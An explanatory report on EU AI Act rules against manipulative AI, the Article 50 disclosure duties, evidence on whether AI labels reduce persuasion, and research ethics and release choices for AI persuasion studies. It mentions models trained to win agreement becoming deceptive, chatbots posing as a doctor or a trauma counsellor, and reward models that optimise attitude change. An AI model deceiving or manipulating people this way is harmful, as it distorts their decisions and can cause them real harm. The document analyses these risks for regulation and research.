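2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
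3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads people to decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even when nobody intended to deceive. The European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only where the system was intended to change behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and harmful effects that nobody intended. This matters because a company that trains a language model only to win agreement might unintentionally make it deceptive.

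The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. The law firm Freshfields reports that significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. There must also be a plausible causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A chatbot that posed as a doctor and talked patients out of a treatment they needed would probably meet all four conditions. A chatbot that won votes with invented statistics would be deceptive, but it is unclear whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

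Persuading people openly with accurate and complete information is legal, and so is much personalized advertising, which the Commission doesn't regard as inherently manipulative (Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The Commission's guidance on the ban isn't binding, so courts will have to settle the difficult cases. It could also be hard to prove which individuals a covert chatbot misled, even if an experiment with thousands of people detected that it moved opinion by 1 percentage point on average.

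### Disclosure duties since August 2026

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the AI Act cover many more systems than the ban does. They require openness about AI but don't restrict how people use it, as Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out. The table gives the three duties most relevant to persuasion, based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and a deployer uses one for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

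| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI | This is already obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Add marks that software can detect | The system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's material |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | For text, a human has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility |

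These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the AI Act to postpone some other deadlines, but it kept this one (COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Only systems that were on the market before 2 August have more time, and only to add the software-readable marks, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The Commission has also published a voluntary code on how to mark and label AI content, separate from the code for general-purpose models.

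A campaign in the EU must therefore make sure voters know its chatbot is an AI. The rules are weaker for written posts, because a campaign could have an employee approve each one and claim the exception for reviewed text. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it on Reddit, but they would have struggled to claim the exception under these rules. It also requires someone to take editorial responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with posting under an invented identity.

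Online platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers. The European Commission encourages them to preserve the marks on AI content, but Article 50 doesn't require it. People who run covert operations will ignore the duties, so the rules help against them only if investigators can find them.

### What a label does not tell the reader

Labelling an AI may not make it less persuasive, even when people see the label. In experiments that varied what people believed about their partner, Boissin and colleagues found that thinking it was an AI made no significant difference to persuasion, Ballot and colleagues found that it reduced persuasion, and Tomaino and Jung found that it increased persuasion.

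All three experiments used conversations, and compared a partner labelled as AI with a supposed human rather than with an unlabelled partner. A small notice under a social media post might have a different effect or go unnoticed. Still, these experiments give little reason to expect labels to reduce persuasion reliably.

Labels are more useful against false identities. A Reddit member who knows that an AI wrote a comment in the voice of a trauma counsellor can disregard the testimony, because the counsellor doesn't exist. But a label doesn't show who is behind a message or whether it is misleading. In the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot, users already knew they were talking with an AI, so a notice saying so would have added nothing. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions and who had given them would have been more useful.

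Detecting AI-generated content is only a partial safeguard. OpenAI adds invisible watermarks and origin data to the images its systems generate, but acknowledges that such tools aren't a complete solution to deception in elections. Text is harder to trace because anyone can reword it. Even a perfect detector would flag accurate AI-written health advice as well as AI-written propaganda, and would miss misleading text written by a human.

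### Consent, debriefing and the choice of topic

Persuasion researchers have to deceive or influence people to some extent, and secrecy is sometimes part of the test, as in the Reddit experiment. But being open with participants may reduce realism less than researchers fear. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds didn't stop it from weakening their conspiracy beliefs. Where the purpose has to stay hidden, researchers can ask people to join a study whose details they will learn afterwards.

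Debriefing works best if researchers plan it before the study starts. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave, for example, required a record of every conversation and a way to keep participants until the end. On a public forum, researchers can write to the people who posted, but they can't reach everyone who read a misleading comment without posting.

A harmless topic reduces the damage if debriefing fails. But people may care little about a question such as when to exercise, which Tomaino and Jung used, and may change their minds more easily than they would on abortion or immigration. Researchers can also study serious topics but argue only for the better-supported side, as in the debunking experiments. This protects participants but can't show whether false arguments are equally persuasive.

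Developers' rules can also hinder outside research. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards. Read literally, these rules could stop an independent researcher from checking whether a model will help with a manipulative campaign. OpenAI can approve exceptions for specific partners, but this gives the company influence over who tests its models.

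### What researchers should release

The case for publishing code, prompts and models is that others can check the results and prepare defences. Chen, Kalla and Le, for example, reused the British information prompt and found that it doesn't make every model more persuasive. Developers could also use published methods to test new models, or train them to recognize and refuse manipulative requests. Bamberger and colleagues released the code for STATe partly for such uses.

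The argument for restricting release is that a propagandist can use the same material without doing the research. This argument is stronger when the material would save them more work. Publishing prompts makes sense because anyone could write a paragraph asking for facts, so a prompt saves a propagandist very little work, while other researchers need the exact wording to repeat an experiment. Search code such as STATe's would save more work, but a propagandist would still need good feedback on which arguments persuade people.

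A reward model trained on changes in people's attitudes supplies that feedback. Few propagandists could afford to collect the conversations used to train the British reward model. That model was also most useful with open-weight models, whose use developers can't monitor. Withholding only the reward model would achieve little if the researchers published the conversations and attitude scores, because others could then use them to train their own.

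Those conversations are also the data independent researchers need most for checking the findings. The original researchers could share them with people who apply for access and agree not to train persuasive systems on them. They could also run the reward model on their own server and let others submit texts for scoring. They would have to limit the number of submissions and record who made them, because a determined user could otherwise submit thousands of drafts and keep the highest-scoring ones.
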